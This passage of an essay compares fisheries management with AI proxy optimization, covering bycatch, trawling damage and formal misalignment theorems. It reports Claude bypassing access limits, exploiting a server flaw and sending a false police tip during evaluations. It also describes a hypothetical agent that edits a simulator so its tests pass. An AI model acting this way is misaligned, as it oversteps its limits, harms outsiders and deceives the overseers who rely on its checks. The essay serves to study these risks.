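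Free and colleagues also tested the method on simulated populations. It detected 77% of weak positive effects when random variation was high, and 85–99% of effects in easier cases. This partly answers the objection that the data are too noisy. But the simulated predators followed the same smooth equation used in the fitting, so the test doesn't establish that the method would detect the kind of sudden drop below a threshold that the seabird study reported.

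The two results may be compatible. Free and colleagues accept that predators must suffer when prey is scarce enough, and suggest that good management in their five regions may have kept prey above that level. The results may also differ because Cury and colleagues measured breeding success, while Free and colleagues measured population growth. Long-lived birds can fail to raise chicks for several years before their population falls noticeably.

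Hilborn and Jensen worked on both skeptical papers, so the papers do not independently confirm each other. Both also had fishing industry support: 27 fishing groups and companies helped fund the 2017 paper, and a research center with an industry advisory board supported the 2021 one. Replication by other researchers would therefore be useful, but these ties are not enough to dismiss the results.

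The disagreement is easier to resolve for particular predators than for predators in general. Great skuas in the North Sea switched to other prey when fishing reduced the sandeels they ate. Cod in the Barents Sea became less productive after both herring and capelin collapsed, which left them with fewer alternatives. Cape gannets in South Africa are one of the two seabird populations with a positive θ. They must return to their nests, so they can't follow fish that move far away. When sardine and anchovy declined nearby, adults spent more effort finding food, and chicks grew more slowly and were more often left exposed to predators.

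The case for leaving more forage fish in the sea is therefore strongest where predators have few other foods or can't travel far, and where the forage fish are a large part of the food web. There is less support for a uniform cut in catches. Free and colleagues suggest that restricting fishing near predators' breeding sites could help more, and some sandeel closures in the North Sea are based on the same reasoning.

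### Species that gain

Industrial fishing has removed many large predators. In nine open-ocean ecosystems, longline catch rates fell from 6–12 fish per 100 hooks to 0.5–2 within the first ten years of industrial fishing, according to data reproduced by the National Research Council. Catch rates are an imperfect measure of abundance, but a decline this large probably meant the predators' prey faced much less danger.

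Some of that prey seems to have benefited. Pauly and Froese cite research showing that northern shrimp tend to be abundant where cod are scarce. They also cite evidence that the seas can now support more lobster in the Gulf of Maine, more warm-water shrimp in several regions and more squid and octopus, because fishing has depleted their predators. An objective that mentions only cod doesn't specify what should happen to other species, so the increase in shrimp is as much a side effect as the loss of a skate. Some side effects of an incomplete objective are therefore good.

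Lobster is the most valuable example of prey that may have benefited from the loss of predators. Nova Scotia's lobster fishery was worth $373.5 million in 2012, when it landed 25,924 tonnes. Eddy and colleagues report that other researchers attribute the high catches to the loss of predators after the cod collapsed. The timing fits, but environmental conditions have also favored lobster, so the loss of predators may not account for the whole increase. According to the same research, the change has left the ecosystem and the economy less resilient.

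An increase in prey can also harm the predator that the fishery targets. Adult herring eat young cod or compete with them for food. If crews deplete the adult cod that eat herring, the herring multiply, fewer young cod survive, and the cod population has more difficulty recovering. Free and colleagues report strong evidence for this in the North Atlantic, and it is one explanation for the negative values of θ they found. The cod manager's yield then depends on a species that the single-species model leaves out.

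Other negative values may have less to do with prey harming predators. A recovering predator can reduce its prey, so predator numbers rise as prey numbers fall. Northern fur seals on St. George Island in the Bering Sea had the most negative response to their main prey, pollock, but pollock had become scarcer near the island while the total stock stayed fairly stable.

The effects can reach further. One hypothesis holds that after whalers depleted the great whales of the North Pacific, orcas that had preyed on the whales switched to other marine mammals, and this switch changed the ecosystem further. People setting whaling quotas would not have found this risk in a model that included only whales.

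Crews that gain from a predator's decline also have a reason to oppose its recovery. The National Research Council points out that rebuilding cod on the North American east coast would mean fewer lobsters, so lobster crews would bear part of the cost. Cod also eat capelin, so cod crews want managers to leave more capelin in the water, while the separate crews that fish for capelin want to catch more. Scientists can estimate how much one fishery would lose for the other to gain, but they can't determine from the biology which crews should have the fish.

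## Damage to the seabed

Many of the animals that a trawl kills on the seabed never reach the deck, so nobody can count them there the way they could count a dead skate that comes up in the net.

Bottom trawls are nets that boats tow along the seabed. Dredges are heavy frames that crews drag through it, mostly for scallops, clams and other shellfish. Both dig into the sediment, crush fragile shells and tear out animals that stand above the bottom. According to *Visions for the North Sea*, heavily trawled areas tend to have fewer large animals, fewer animals attached to the seabed and more mobile scavengers. Trawling also removes sponges, empty shells and other small structures that young fish feed around. Fishers noticed the damage long ago. Scientific American's *Net Loss* quotes an early English petition against a towed net whose iron "destroys the flowers of the land below water".

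This damage affects a stock assessment only if it changes r or K for the target species. If the loss of sponges left young cod with less food, the estimated MSY for cod would fall, but the assessment would not show why.

### Depletion and recovery

Researchers who study trawling have adapted the Schaefer model to the seabed. B is now the biomass of the animals living on a patch of ground, and K is what their biomass would be without trawling. Let T be the number of times a year that trawls sweep the patch on average (the literature usually calls this F, or the swept-area ratio). Let d be the share of the animals that each pass removes. Trawling then removes animals at a yearly rate of T × d, which takes the place of the fishing rate in the earlier equation B = K(1 − F/r):

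B/K = 1 − Td/r

The ratio B/K is the relative status of the seabed. It is 1 where nobody trawls and falls to 0 when T reaches r/d.

*Global analysis of depletion and recovery of seabed biota after bottom trawling disturbance* (Hiddink, Jennings and colleagues, 2017) provides the main estimates of d and r. It combines 46 experiments, which measured the animals lost when researchers trawled a patch of seabed, with 24 studies that compared heavily and lightly trawled parts of commercial fishing grounds. The experiments gave d for each type of gear, and gear that dug deeper removed more animals. In the comparisons, biomass was 15.5% lower for each extra pass a year. That decline depends on both d and r, so Hiddink and colleagues used the experimental values of d to calculate r, which was 0.82 a year for an untrawled community. The last column of the table applies the equation to these figures.

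| Gear | Average depth dug (cm) | Animals removed per pass | Status at one pass a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter trawl (two doors hold the net open) | 2.4 | 6% | 0.93 |
| Beam trawl (a rigid beam holds it open) | 2.7 | 14% | 0.83 |
| Towed dredge | 5.5 | 20% | 0.76 |
| Hydraulic dredge (water jets loosen the sediment) | 16.1 | 41% | 0.50 |

At this value of r, a community that trawling has cut to half of its untrawled biomass needs 3.6 years to return to 95%, with an uncertainty range of 1.9 to 6.4 years. Small experiments had suggested 25 to 500 days, but animals from nearby untrawled ground can quickly fill a small test plot, which they can't do on a large fishing ground. In three places where commercial trawling stopped, recovery took four to five years, which fits the new estimate. Before Hong Kong banned trawling, boats could trawl each square meter of one harbor three times a day,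 according to *Recovery of tropical marine benthos after a trawl ban*. Two and a half years after the ban, surveys found more animals and more species.

These recovery times are for total biomass, and a patch can regain its old biomass with different species. A particular species' recovery time depends mainly on its lifespan. In *Assessment of Bottom Trawl Impacts on the Status of Seabed Communities in European Seas*, Hiddink, Valanko and colleagues (2026) estimate r as 5.31 divided by the maximum lifespan in years. A clam that lives for 5 years would have an r of 1.06, and a sponge that lives for 50 years an r of 0.106. Suppose each pass of an otter trawl removes 6% of the clams and 6% of the sponges.

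| Passes a year | Status of the clam | Status of the sponge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0 |

Two passes a year barely affect the clam but eliminate the sponge. The real difference is probably larger, because each pass is likely to harm a sponge that sticks up from the bottom more than a buried clam.

In the same model, recovery from half of K to 95% of K takes 2.94/r years, a little over half of the maximum lifespan. This is about 3 years for the clam and 28 for the sponge. A coral with a maximum lifespan of 300 years would need about 166, although this estimate extrapolates far beyond the sediment animals on which the formula is based. National Fisherman's *What science says about the sustainability of trawling*, which mostly defends the industry, acknowledges that a few trawl passes may wipe out soft corals and sponges and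 that they may take decades to return. If none are left, the equation predicts no recovery until young animals arrive from elsewhere.

### The extent of trawling

Amoroso, Pitcher and colleagues (2018), in *Bottom trawl fishing footprints on the world's continental shelves*, used satellite tracking data and logbooks to map trawling in 24 regions, down to a depth of 1,000 meters. They estimated that boats had trawled 14% of this area at least once during study periods of two to six years. The share was below 10% in Australian and New Zealand waters and much of Alaska, and above 50% in some European seas. Earlier writers had suggested that trawling covered perhaps half of the world's continental shelf each year.

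Estimates of how much of the seabed is trawled depend heavily on the size of the squares used to map it. Amoroso and colleagues got 34% when they counted all of every square kilometer in which any trawling took place, and 12–14% when they allowed for untouched ground within those squares. Larger squares give higher estimates, which explains some of the older, higher figures.

The researchers excluded regions where they had data on less than 70% of the trawling. The remaining 24 regions account for only about a fifth of the world's trawl landings and leave out heavily trawled waters such as those of Southeast Asia, so a global figure could be considerably higher.

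A footprint also counts an area of mud the same as an equal area of coral. In *Vessel tracking data maps out the impact of trawling around the world* (Cannon 2018), Amoroso said that "the footprint doesn't mean much" without maps of habitats and estimates of how fast they recover. *Trawl impacts on the relative status of biotic communities* (Pitcher, Hiddink and colleagues 2022) supplied both, and applied the depletion model to the same regions in squares of about one kilometer, using updated estimates of d and r for gravel, sand and mud.

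The average status was above 0.9 in 15 of the 24 regions. Two-thirds of the seabed lay in squares with no trawling, and 93% of the seabed had a status above 0.8. The lowest averages were in Europe: 0.25 in the Adriatic, 0.60 west of Iberia and 0.63 in the Skagerrak and Kattegat, between Denmark, Norway and Sweden. In 68% of the Adriatic the estimated status was zero. Hardier animals may survive there, but those of average or greater sensitivity to trawling should be gone.

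Status was also higher where fleets did not overfish, averaging more than 0.95 in regions where most stocks had a fishing rate below F_MSY. Pitcher and colleagues conclude that good management of the catch and protection of the seabed are complementary goals. The example stock suggests that this is true up to a point. If the fleet cuts its fishing rate from 0.6 to 0.4 with the same gear, the lasting catch rises from 150 tonnes a year to 200, and the trawls sweep a third less ground. A further cut to 0.2 halves the swept area but reduces the catch by 50 tonnes a year, so a manager who cares only about yield has no reason to make it.

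All these status figures are predictions from maps of trawling, and nobody sampled each square to check them. The 2022 study builds on the 2018 trawling footprints and the 2017 recovery data, so an error in the recovery rates would carry through to its results. Hiddink, Pitcher, Amoroso and Hilborn took part in all three studies. The funders of the 2017 study included two charitable foundations, several public bodies and 16 seafood companies and trade groups.

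### What an average leaves out

An average over area gives each square kilometer the same weight, whatever lives there. Suppose a region has 100 square kilometers of seabed, corals grow on only two of them, and trawling destroys everything on those two but leaves the rest undamaged. The average status is 0.98, and the region has no corals left. The sediment studies are even less informative about reefs because they exclude reefs. No study of reefs or other habitats that animals build met the standards of the 2017 synthesis, and Pitcher and colleagues lacked maps of such habitats for all their regions.

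By one estimate, highly sensitive animals can't persist where trawls pass more than 0.35 times a year, or about once every three years. To stay above a status of 0.8, they need fewer than 0.07 passes a year, or about one every 14 years. Trawling exceeded the 0.35 limit on 0.2% of the seabed in southern Chile and 82% in the Adriatic. It exceeded that limit on more than 20% of the seabed in ten regions, nine of them European.

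The average amount of trawling can also be misleading, because the damage depends on how the trawling is distributed. Suppose boats sweep a total of 10 square kilometers a year on a 10-square-kilometer ground. If they spread out evenly, every patch gets one pass a year, and the sponge in the earlier example settles at a status of 0.43. If they make five passes over the same 2 square kilometers, the sponge disappears there but is untouched on the other 8, so its average status is 0.80. The clam averages 0.94 either way. Concentrated trawling is therefore much better overall for slow-growing animals, except those that live mainly on the trawled ground.

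European trawling is very uneven. The 2026 assessment by Hiddink and colleagues found no trawling in 41% of the area it covered, while boats swept one square in Italian waters about 70 times a year. Some of that 41% may be trawled, because the data omit several countries' fleets and most small boats.

In that assessment, the researchers also calculated one status for the whole community and another for its most sensitive animals, the longest-lived 10% of its biomass. They chose 0.75 as the threshold for good condition. Among animals living on the surface of the seabed, such as starfish and sponges, the whole community passed in 79% of the combinations of region and habitat, but the longest-lived tenth passed in only 46%. Animals buried in the sediment did much better, at 98% for the whole community and 94% for the longest-lived tenth, partly because they live shorter lives and partly because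 researchers had sampled them in less heavily trawled areas.

Two other recent results support this. Hiddink and colleagues cite a 2025 assessment by Stephenson and colleagues that applied a similar approach to vulnerable seabed animals around New Zealand and found more severe effects on some groups in some areas. *Tracking the impact of bottom trawling on benthic habitat status*, a study of Spain's Atlantic waters, found that trawling affected 7.8% of the northern shelf and up to 53% of the shelf in the Gulf of Cadiz. Between the two periods it compared, trawling became less intense, but its extent stayed largely the same. Reducing intensity without reducing extent helps clams more than sponges, because a few passes a year may be as fatal to a sponge as twenty.

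### The seabed before anyone measured it

Pitcher and colleagues describe large areas of seabed as little affected by trawling, while historical ecologists, who study old records of the sea, describe European waters as highly degraded. Much of the disagreement is about what today's seabed should be compared with.

The best historical evidence concerns the European flat oyster, which once built raised reefs out of living oysters and old shells. In *Records reveal the vast historical extent of European oyster reef ecosystems*, Thurstan, McCormick and colleagues (2024) collected 1,667 records from sources including nautical charts, newspapers and government reports. Reefs of recorded size covered more than 1.7 million hectares, and naturalists had found 190 other species living on them. No known wild reef larger than one hectare remains. According to an 1879 account, 20 boats took seven years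 to dredge away the oysters in Ramsey Bay, on the Isle of Man, and left the water there about 1.8 meters deeper.

A single record from the southern North Sea makes up 87% of the total area, so the estimate of 1.7 million hectares could be far off. It could also be too low, because sources gave a size for reefs at only about a quarter of the locations, and most of them described reefs that people were already fishing. The near-total loss is much better established than the original area. According to Thurstan and colleagues, fishing started the loss, and pollution, introduced species and disease added to it from the late nineteenth century on.

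Oyster reefs are also an imperfect example of an omitted attribute, because in many places the crews were fishing for the oysters. The loss of the oysters was partly overfishing, like the loss of northern cod. The side effect was the loss of the reef and the other species that lived on it. Fishing for other species may have done similar damage. Thurstan told Scientific American, in *Fishermen Report on Catches from Beyond the Grave*, that nineteenth-century trawling had dramatically changed seabed communities decades before anyone collected fisheries statistics.

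The depletion model doesn't account for losses from long ago, because status depends only on recent trawling. A patch of mud where an oyster reef stood in 1850 gets a status of 1 if no boat trawls it today. Oceanographic Magazine's *Behind the headlines does the UK need protecting from trawling* raises the question of how much of Britain's soft seabed is natural, which can't be determined from status.

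The modelers have partly corrected for this problem. They estimate recovery rates for a community without trawling, which gives more weight to slow-growing species. The European assessment used samples from lightly trawled places or adjusted statistically for trawling. These corrections work only for species that still turn up in the samples. Hiddink and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that past trawling may have removed the most sensitive animals from the grounds they compared, and that this effect is probably strongest for reef builders such as sponges and corals.

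Even assessments of the seabed's current condition use different methods. Pitcher and colleagues estimated that 72% of the North Sea's seabed had a status of at least 0.8. Another assessment, based on expert ratings of each habitat's sensitivity, classed 58% of the greater North Sea and Celtic Seas as highly disturbed. The two figures don't directly contradict each other because they cover different areas and use different measures, but a minister could cite either one.

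The status figures are reasonable evidence of how much today's sediment communities would gain if trawling stopped, but poor evidence of how much fishing has already destroyed. Which of these counts as the condition of the seabed depends on the baseline, which also affects what managers try to protect with closed areas. Ending trawling would probably not be enough to restore the oyster reefs, because young oysters tend to settle among other oysters and few places still have enough of them to start a reef.

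## A formal model of incomplete objectives, applied to fishing and to AI

Fishing for a single target has wiped out some omitted species, left others almost untouched and helped a few. The harm from pursuing an incomplete objective therefore depends on the circumstances. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which serious harm is certain. Its model was intended for AI systems but is abstract enough to test against a fishery.

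### The model

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a human cares about L attributes of the world. A state of the world is a list of numbers s = (s₁, ..., s_L), one for each attribute. The human's utility, U(s), measures how good the state is overall and increases with each attribute.

The attributes can't all be high at once because resources are limited. A constraint function C(s) measures how far a state exceeds the available resources, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C rises whenever any attribute rises, so lowering one attribute always frees resources for another. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, b_i.

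The human can't change the world directly and relies on a robot, representing any AI agent. The robot optimizes a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the human wants. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes, but it includes only J of the L attributes. The robot moves through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps increasing it forever if it has no upper limit. The results hold for any route the robot takes.

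### An example with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts on a website. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

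Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the website starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue and little good engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 100, and utility is 16. The table shows what happens if the robot raises the first two attributes equally and lowers the other two only as much as necessary.

| Each attribute in the proxy | Each omitted attribute | Proxy (sum of two) | Utility (sum of four) |
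|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot first raises utility to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, and then lowers it to about 14.1, below its starting value. The proxy rises throughout, so a designer who watched only the proxy would not know when to stop the robot.

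The trade gets worse because resource use grows with the square of each attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources it uses. In this example it is 1/(2s_i), or 1/2 for an attribute at 1 and 1/14 for an attribute at 7. Moving resources from diversity to revenue raises utility as long as revenue has the higher sensitivity. Once the revenue attributes pass 5, moving more resources to them lowers utility. In the last step of the table, the robot gives up 2 points of the omitted attributes to gain 0.14 points of the proxy.

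### Theorem 1: omitted attributes fall to their minimum

In the example, both omitted attributes end at zero. Theorem 1 generalizes this result to any continuous proxy that increases with each of the J attributes it includes, where J < L. If the robot's optimization converges to a state s*, then s*_k = b_k for every omitted attribute k.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot settled at a state where some omitted attribute was still above its minimum. It could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be possible and score higher, so the robot had not finished optimizing.

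The human may still end up better off even if the robot destroys something they value. If the proxy in the example were the sum of three attributes instead of two, the robot would raise those three to about 5.8 each and reduce the fourth to zero. Utility would rise from 16 at the start to 17.3, because the gains in the three attributes would outweigh the loss of the fourth.

### Theorem 2: when the harm has no limit

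Theorem 2 identifies when full optimization can make the human as badly off as one cares to name. It concerns the states that are both possible and at least as good as some level u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

This set has to be compact for every u, which here means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while the state remains possible and its utility stays at u or above. According to the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that full optimization leaves utility at u or lower whenever b_k < B.

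For example, a client might have $100 in each of two bank accounts, care about the total, and tell an adviser to maximize the first account. If transfers are free, the adviser can empty or even overdraw the second account without the client losing anything. The balances can move apart without limit while the total stays at $200, so the set is not compact.

Now suppose the bank keeps 10% of every transfer. Moving enough money in either direction makes the total arbitrarily low, so the set is compact. If the second account has no overdraft, the adviser can move only $100, and the client loses $10. If the overdraft is unlimited, the client's loss is too. Extreme trades are bad for the client because the set is compact, and the adviser can make them because the second account's minimum is low.

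To prove that compactness leads to harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start with the possible states whose utility is at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. If the minimum for attribute k is low enough, the robot can raise the proxy score above this maximum by lowering k from that state. No state in the set scores that high, so any possible state that does has utility below u. A robot that optimizes fully will eventually reach such scores.

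For the other direction, suppose the set is not compact. Some attribute can then go to infinity while utility stays at u or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that a robot can maximize in this way, with utility repeatedly returning to u or above, so harm is not certain for every proxy.

Diminishing returns are a common source of compactness, because each further increase in an attribute is worth less or requires giving up more of the others. In the website example, the minimum of zero keeps the damage small. Harm is also no longer guaranteed if the robot must leave omitted attributes unchanged, or if the human can keep revising the proxy.

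### How well the model fits fishing

Fishing can produce the same rise and fall in utility. Consider the slowest-growing species that the nets catch along with the example stock, and suppose society values five tonnes of it in the sea as much as one tonne of yearly catch. Without fishing, there are 1,000 tonnes of this species, worth as much as 200 tonnes of yearly catch. At a fishing rate of 0.15, the fleet lands 122 tonnes of the target each year, and the 500 tonnes of the slow-growing species left in the sea are worth another 100, for a total of 222. At the target's F_MSY of 0.4, the catch reaches its maximum of 200 tonnes but the slow-growing species is gone, so the total is 200, the same as without fishing.

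But Theorem 1 does not describe this fishery. Under management for MSY, the second species in the same nets, with a growth rate of 0.5, settles at 200 tonnes, whereas if the theorem applied, every omitted species would be pushed to its minimum. The manager has no reason to fish harder, because the target's catch peaks at a fishing rate of 0.4, and killing the last 200 tonnes of the other species would add nothing to that catch.

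The theorem fails here because it relies on a constraint under which giving up any omitted attribute frees resources for the proxy. Catching a skate in a cod net frees no resources that the cod manager wants. The harm to skates depends on how much fishing effort the fleet uses and how easily its gear catches them, and a species the gear never touches may be unaffected.

The theorem fits predators better, because they compete with the fleet for the same fish. In the earlier predator example, a fleet fishing the prey at a rate of 0.4 lands 120 tonnes a year if nobody fishes the predator, and 200 tonnes once the predator is gone. A manager who wanted only the prey catch and could also set the fishing rate on the predator would eliminate the predator. In simulations of the Scotian Shelf by Eddy and colleagues, maximizing the total catch similarly caused sharks and other large predators to collapse.

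This difference depends partly on how much the manager controls. Fisheries managers control only a few things, chiefly the amount of fishing and the gear, while the robot in the model can eventually make any trade-off that raises its score. An optimizer that controls more can find more ways to raise its score at the expense of omitted attributes, which makes it more like the robot.

Ending overfishing can benefit both the catch and what the objective leaves out, as in the trawling example. In the model's terms, an overfished sea has C(s) < 0, so several attributes can improve without making others worse.

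### How much an objective would have to specify

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the objective is incomplete. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's values an objective must contain for a highly capable AI to pursue it safely.

In the model, an outcome is a full record of what happens, and the true reward r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer first gives the AI a proxy reward, r̂. The AI then learns its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the designer conveys the proxy in a message of fixed length, the message must have at least that many bits.

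Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best expected reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's values. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there. The second, V̄, with a standard deviation of σ̄, is the best expected reward when a highly capable AI optimizes an objective chosen without any information about people's values. The researchers expect V̄ to be near zero and far below V₀, because a capable AI could rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

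Their own Theorem 1 gives the information needed to reach that threshold on average:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d_KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

For each outcome, there is some probability that a capable AI would produce it if it tried, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the highest of these probabilities. d_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions are two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. The divergence is roughly proportional to the information needed to pick out one good outcome.

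The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the AI will be able to reach. The problem is like writing instructions for a shopper when any one of a million shops might be open and no two sell the same goods. The instructions have to lead to a good purchase in most of the shops, and knowing what is good in one shop doesn't help in another, so they need a million times as much information as instructions for a single shop.

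If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs at least 4 million bits (half a megabyte) if p is one in a million, or half a gigabyte if p is one in a billion. Developers can easily supply that much data, so the theorem alone does not show that a safe objective is infeasible.

Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic numbers are far larger. For a coding agent, an outcome is a long record of prompts, data and test logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. The designer might also need millions or billions of alternatives. But the divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/(V̄ + σ̄/2), so it reaches terabytes only if good outcomes are an extremely small share of all possible records.

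The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that people would hate a blackout on Monday would not help an AI predict how they would feel about the same blackout on Tuesday. Real preferences have far more structure, which an AI can use to generalize.

A second version of the theorem relaxes this assumption. It sorts outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and rewards are independent across groups. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the chance that the AI can reach at least one outcome in a group. Suppose a group contains a thousand outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable. If those chances are independent, the AI can reach the group about one time in a thousand, and the bound falls a thousandfold. If the AI can reach either all of the outcomes or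 none, the bound stays the same. Marklund and colleagues consider something close to this second case more natural, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments.

Even the relaxed version doesn't let an AI generalize from one group to another, which people do whenever they apply a broad rule such as "don't cut off anyone's electricity." Marklund and colleagues leave this generalization to future work. Their result is a good argument against trying to make an objective safe by ruling out bad outcomes one by one, but much weaker evidence about an AI that has learned general principles of what people value. The result also applies to an AI that optimizes a fixed objective as far as it can, and the same researchers show that a more constrained optimizer can still be useful.

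A fisheries manager has an easier problem, because a fishing rate can lead to only a narrow range of outcomes. In the three-species example, the instruction to keep the rate at or below 0.15 would be enough to keep every species at or above half its unfished biomass.

### Evidence from AI systems

Twitter's ranking of posts in 2023 was a close counterpart to the website example. It relied on predictions of ten kinds of user engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with a list of the newest posts from accounts the user followed.

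In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the top ten tweets from each version. The users rated the tweets in random order. The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the list of newest posts, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
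| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. The proxy therefore improved while several things it left out got worse. But readers were also slightly happier and slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. These mixed results look more like the effects of a fishery than the outcome in Theorem 1, where every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The harm was greatest for political tweets, where engagement and what people said they wanted differed most clearly.

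Milli and colleagues also tested a different proxy, which picked the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that user had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones the engagement ranking had chosen. However, partisanship fell mainly because users saw fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility toward users' political opponents hardly changed. The new proxy reduced some side effects but may have reinforced users' existing views.

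The study measured reactions to individual tweets at one point in time, so it can't show lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political polarization over periods of up to three months. Those experiments couldn't detect whether ranking changes what people choose to post. A newer study of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, supports treating engagement as a proxy. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes engagement as at best an indirect measure of the values users say they hold.

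AI agents can have more direct side effects than a ranking, because they act on websites and other software themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases involving Claude, the company's AI model. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

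On 18 July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions were to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was a side effect, like a skate caught in a cod net, because the model affected outsiders while doing a task that had nothing to do with them.

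Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. These examples can't show how often such actions occur, and they don't establish that hard optimization was the cause. A model that misjudged what it was allowed to do could have sent the same tip.

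### Where AI differs from fishing

An AI system may be able to change the measurement it is supposed to improve. Fishing crews can misreport their catches, but they don't run the research surveys. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that manages software for a power grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and edits the simulator so the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a serious blackout grows.

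A fishery manager who wants only yield has no reason to fish beyond F_MSY, and this limit protects some of the species that the objective omits. An agent that can alter its own measurements may have no such limit, because it may be able to keep raising its score however much damage it does.

AI systems can also act much faster than a fishery. The slowest species in the bycatch example took decades to disappear, long enough for many annual surveys. An agent can submit a form in moments, but Anthropic published its report nearly three months after the false tip. Regular human correction protects the human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react. However, a developer can cut off an agent's access immediately, while the barndoor skate needed decades to recover.

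Finally, an AI agent may affect things that nobody has thought to list. Biologists can identify most of the larger animals on a fishing ground and check which ones the nets catch. A general-purpose agent on the open web might affect things as unrelated as a police investigation and a stranger's business. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually correct an objective once they know about a particular failure, but they can't list every possible failure in advance. Fisheries have had surprises too, such as orcas possibly switching from whales to other prey, but biologists at least had a food web in which to look for the connection.

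## Limits on harm to what the objective leaves out

One way to deal with an incomplete objective is to keep it but limit the harm done in pursuing it. A fishery manager still tries to maximize the catch of the target species, but may not harm some other species or place by more than a set amount. Fisheries agencies have used limits like this for decades. AI researchers have tried to build a more general version, called an impact measure, that would also cover things nobody has listed.

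### Caps and selective gear

A bycatch cap limits how many animals of a non-target species a fishery may kill. Once the fishery reaches the cap, it must stop, even if it hasn't caught its quota of the target species. Unlike a landing limit, the cap also covers animals that crews throw back dead. A cap works only if someone counts the dead animals before crews discard them, which usually requires observers or cameras on the boats.

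In the earlier bycatch example, keeping the slowest species at 500 tonnes, half its unfished biomass, meant cutting the fishing rate to 0.15. This reduced the target catch by 39%, from 200 tonnes a year to about 122. Capping the slowest species' catch at 75 tonnes a year, the amount it can replace at that size, would have the same effect on the target catch.

Selective gear reduces the catch that the fleet must give up to stay under the cap. If half of the slow fish escape unharmed, the fleet can fish the target at 0.3 before it reaches the cap.

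| Slow fish that escape | Highest fishing rate on the target | Target catch (tonnes a year) | Cost of the limit (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 122 | 78 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 150 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 188 | 12 |
| 62.5% or more | 0.40 | 200 | 0 |

In the last row the limit costs nothing, because 0.4 is already the target's F_MSY.

The best-known selective gear is the turtle excluder device, a metal grid inside a shrimp trawl. Shrimp pass between the bars, while turtles slide along them and out through a flap in the net. The US fisheries agency approves a design only if it releases at least 97% of turtles in trials. If the slow species could escape that easily, a fleet fishing at 0.4 would impose a rate of only 0.012 on it, and it would settle at 960 tonnes. Results at sea depend on the crew, since turtles can't escape if someone has tied the flap shut. The grid also relies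 on a large difference in size between the animals, so it would be little help with two fish of similar size on the same reef.

### A limit that follows the population

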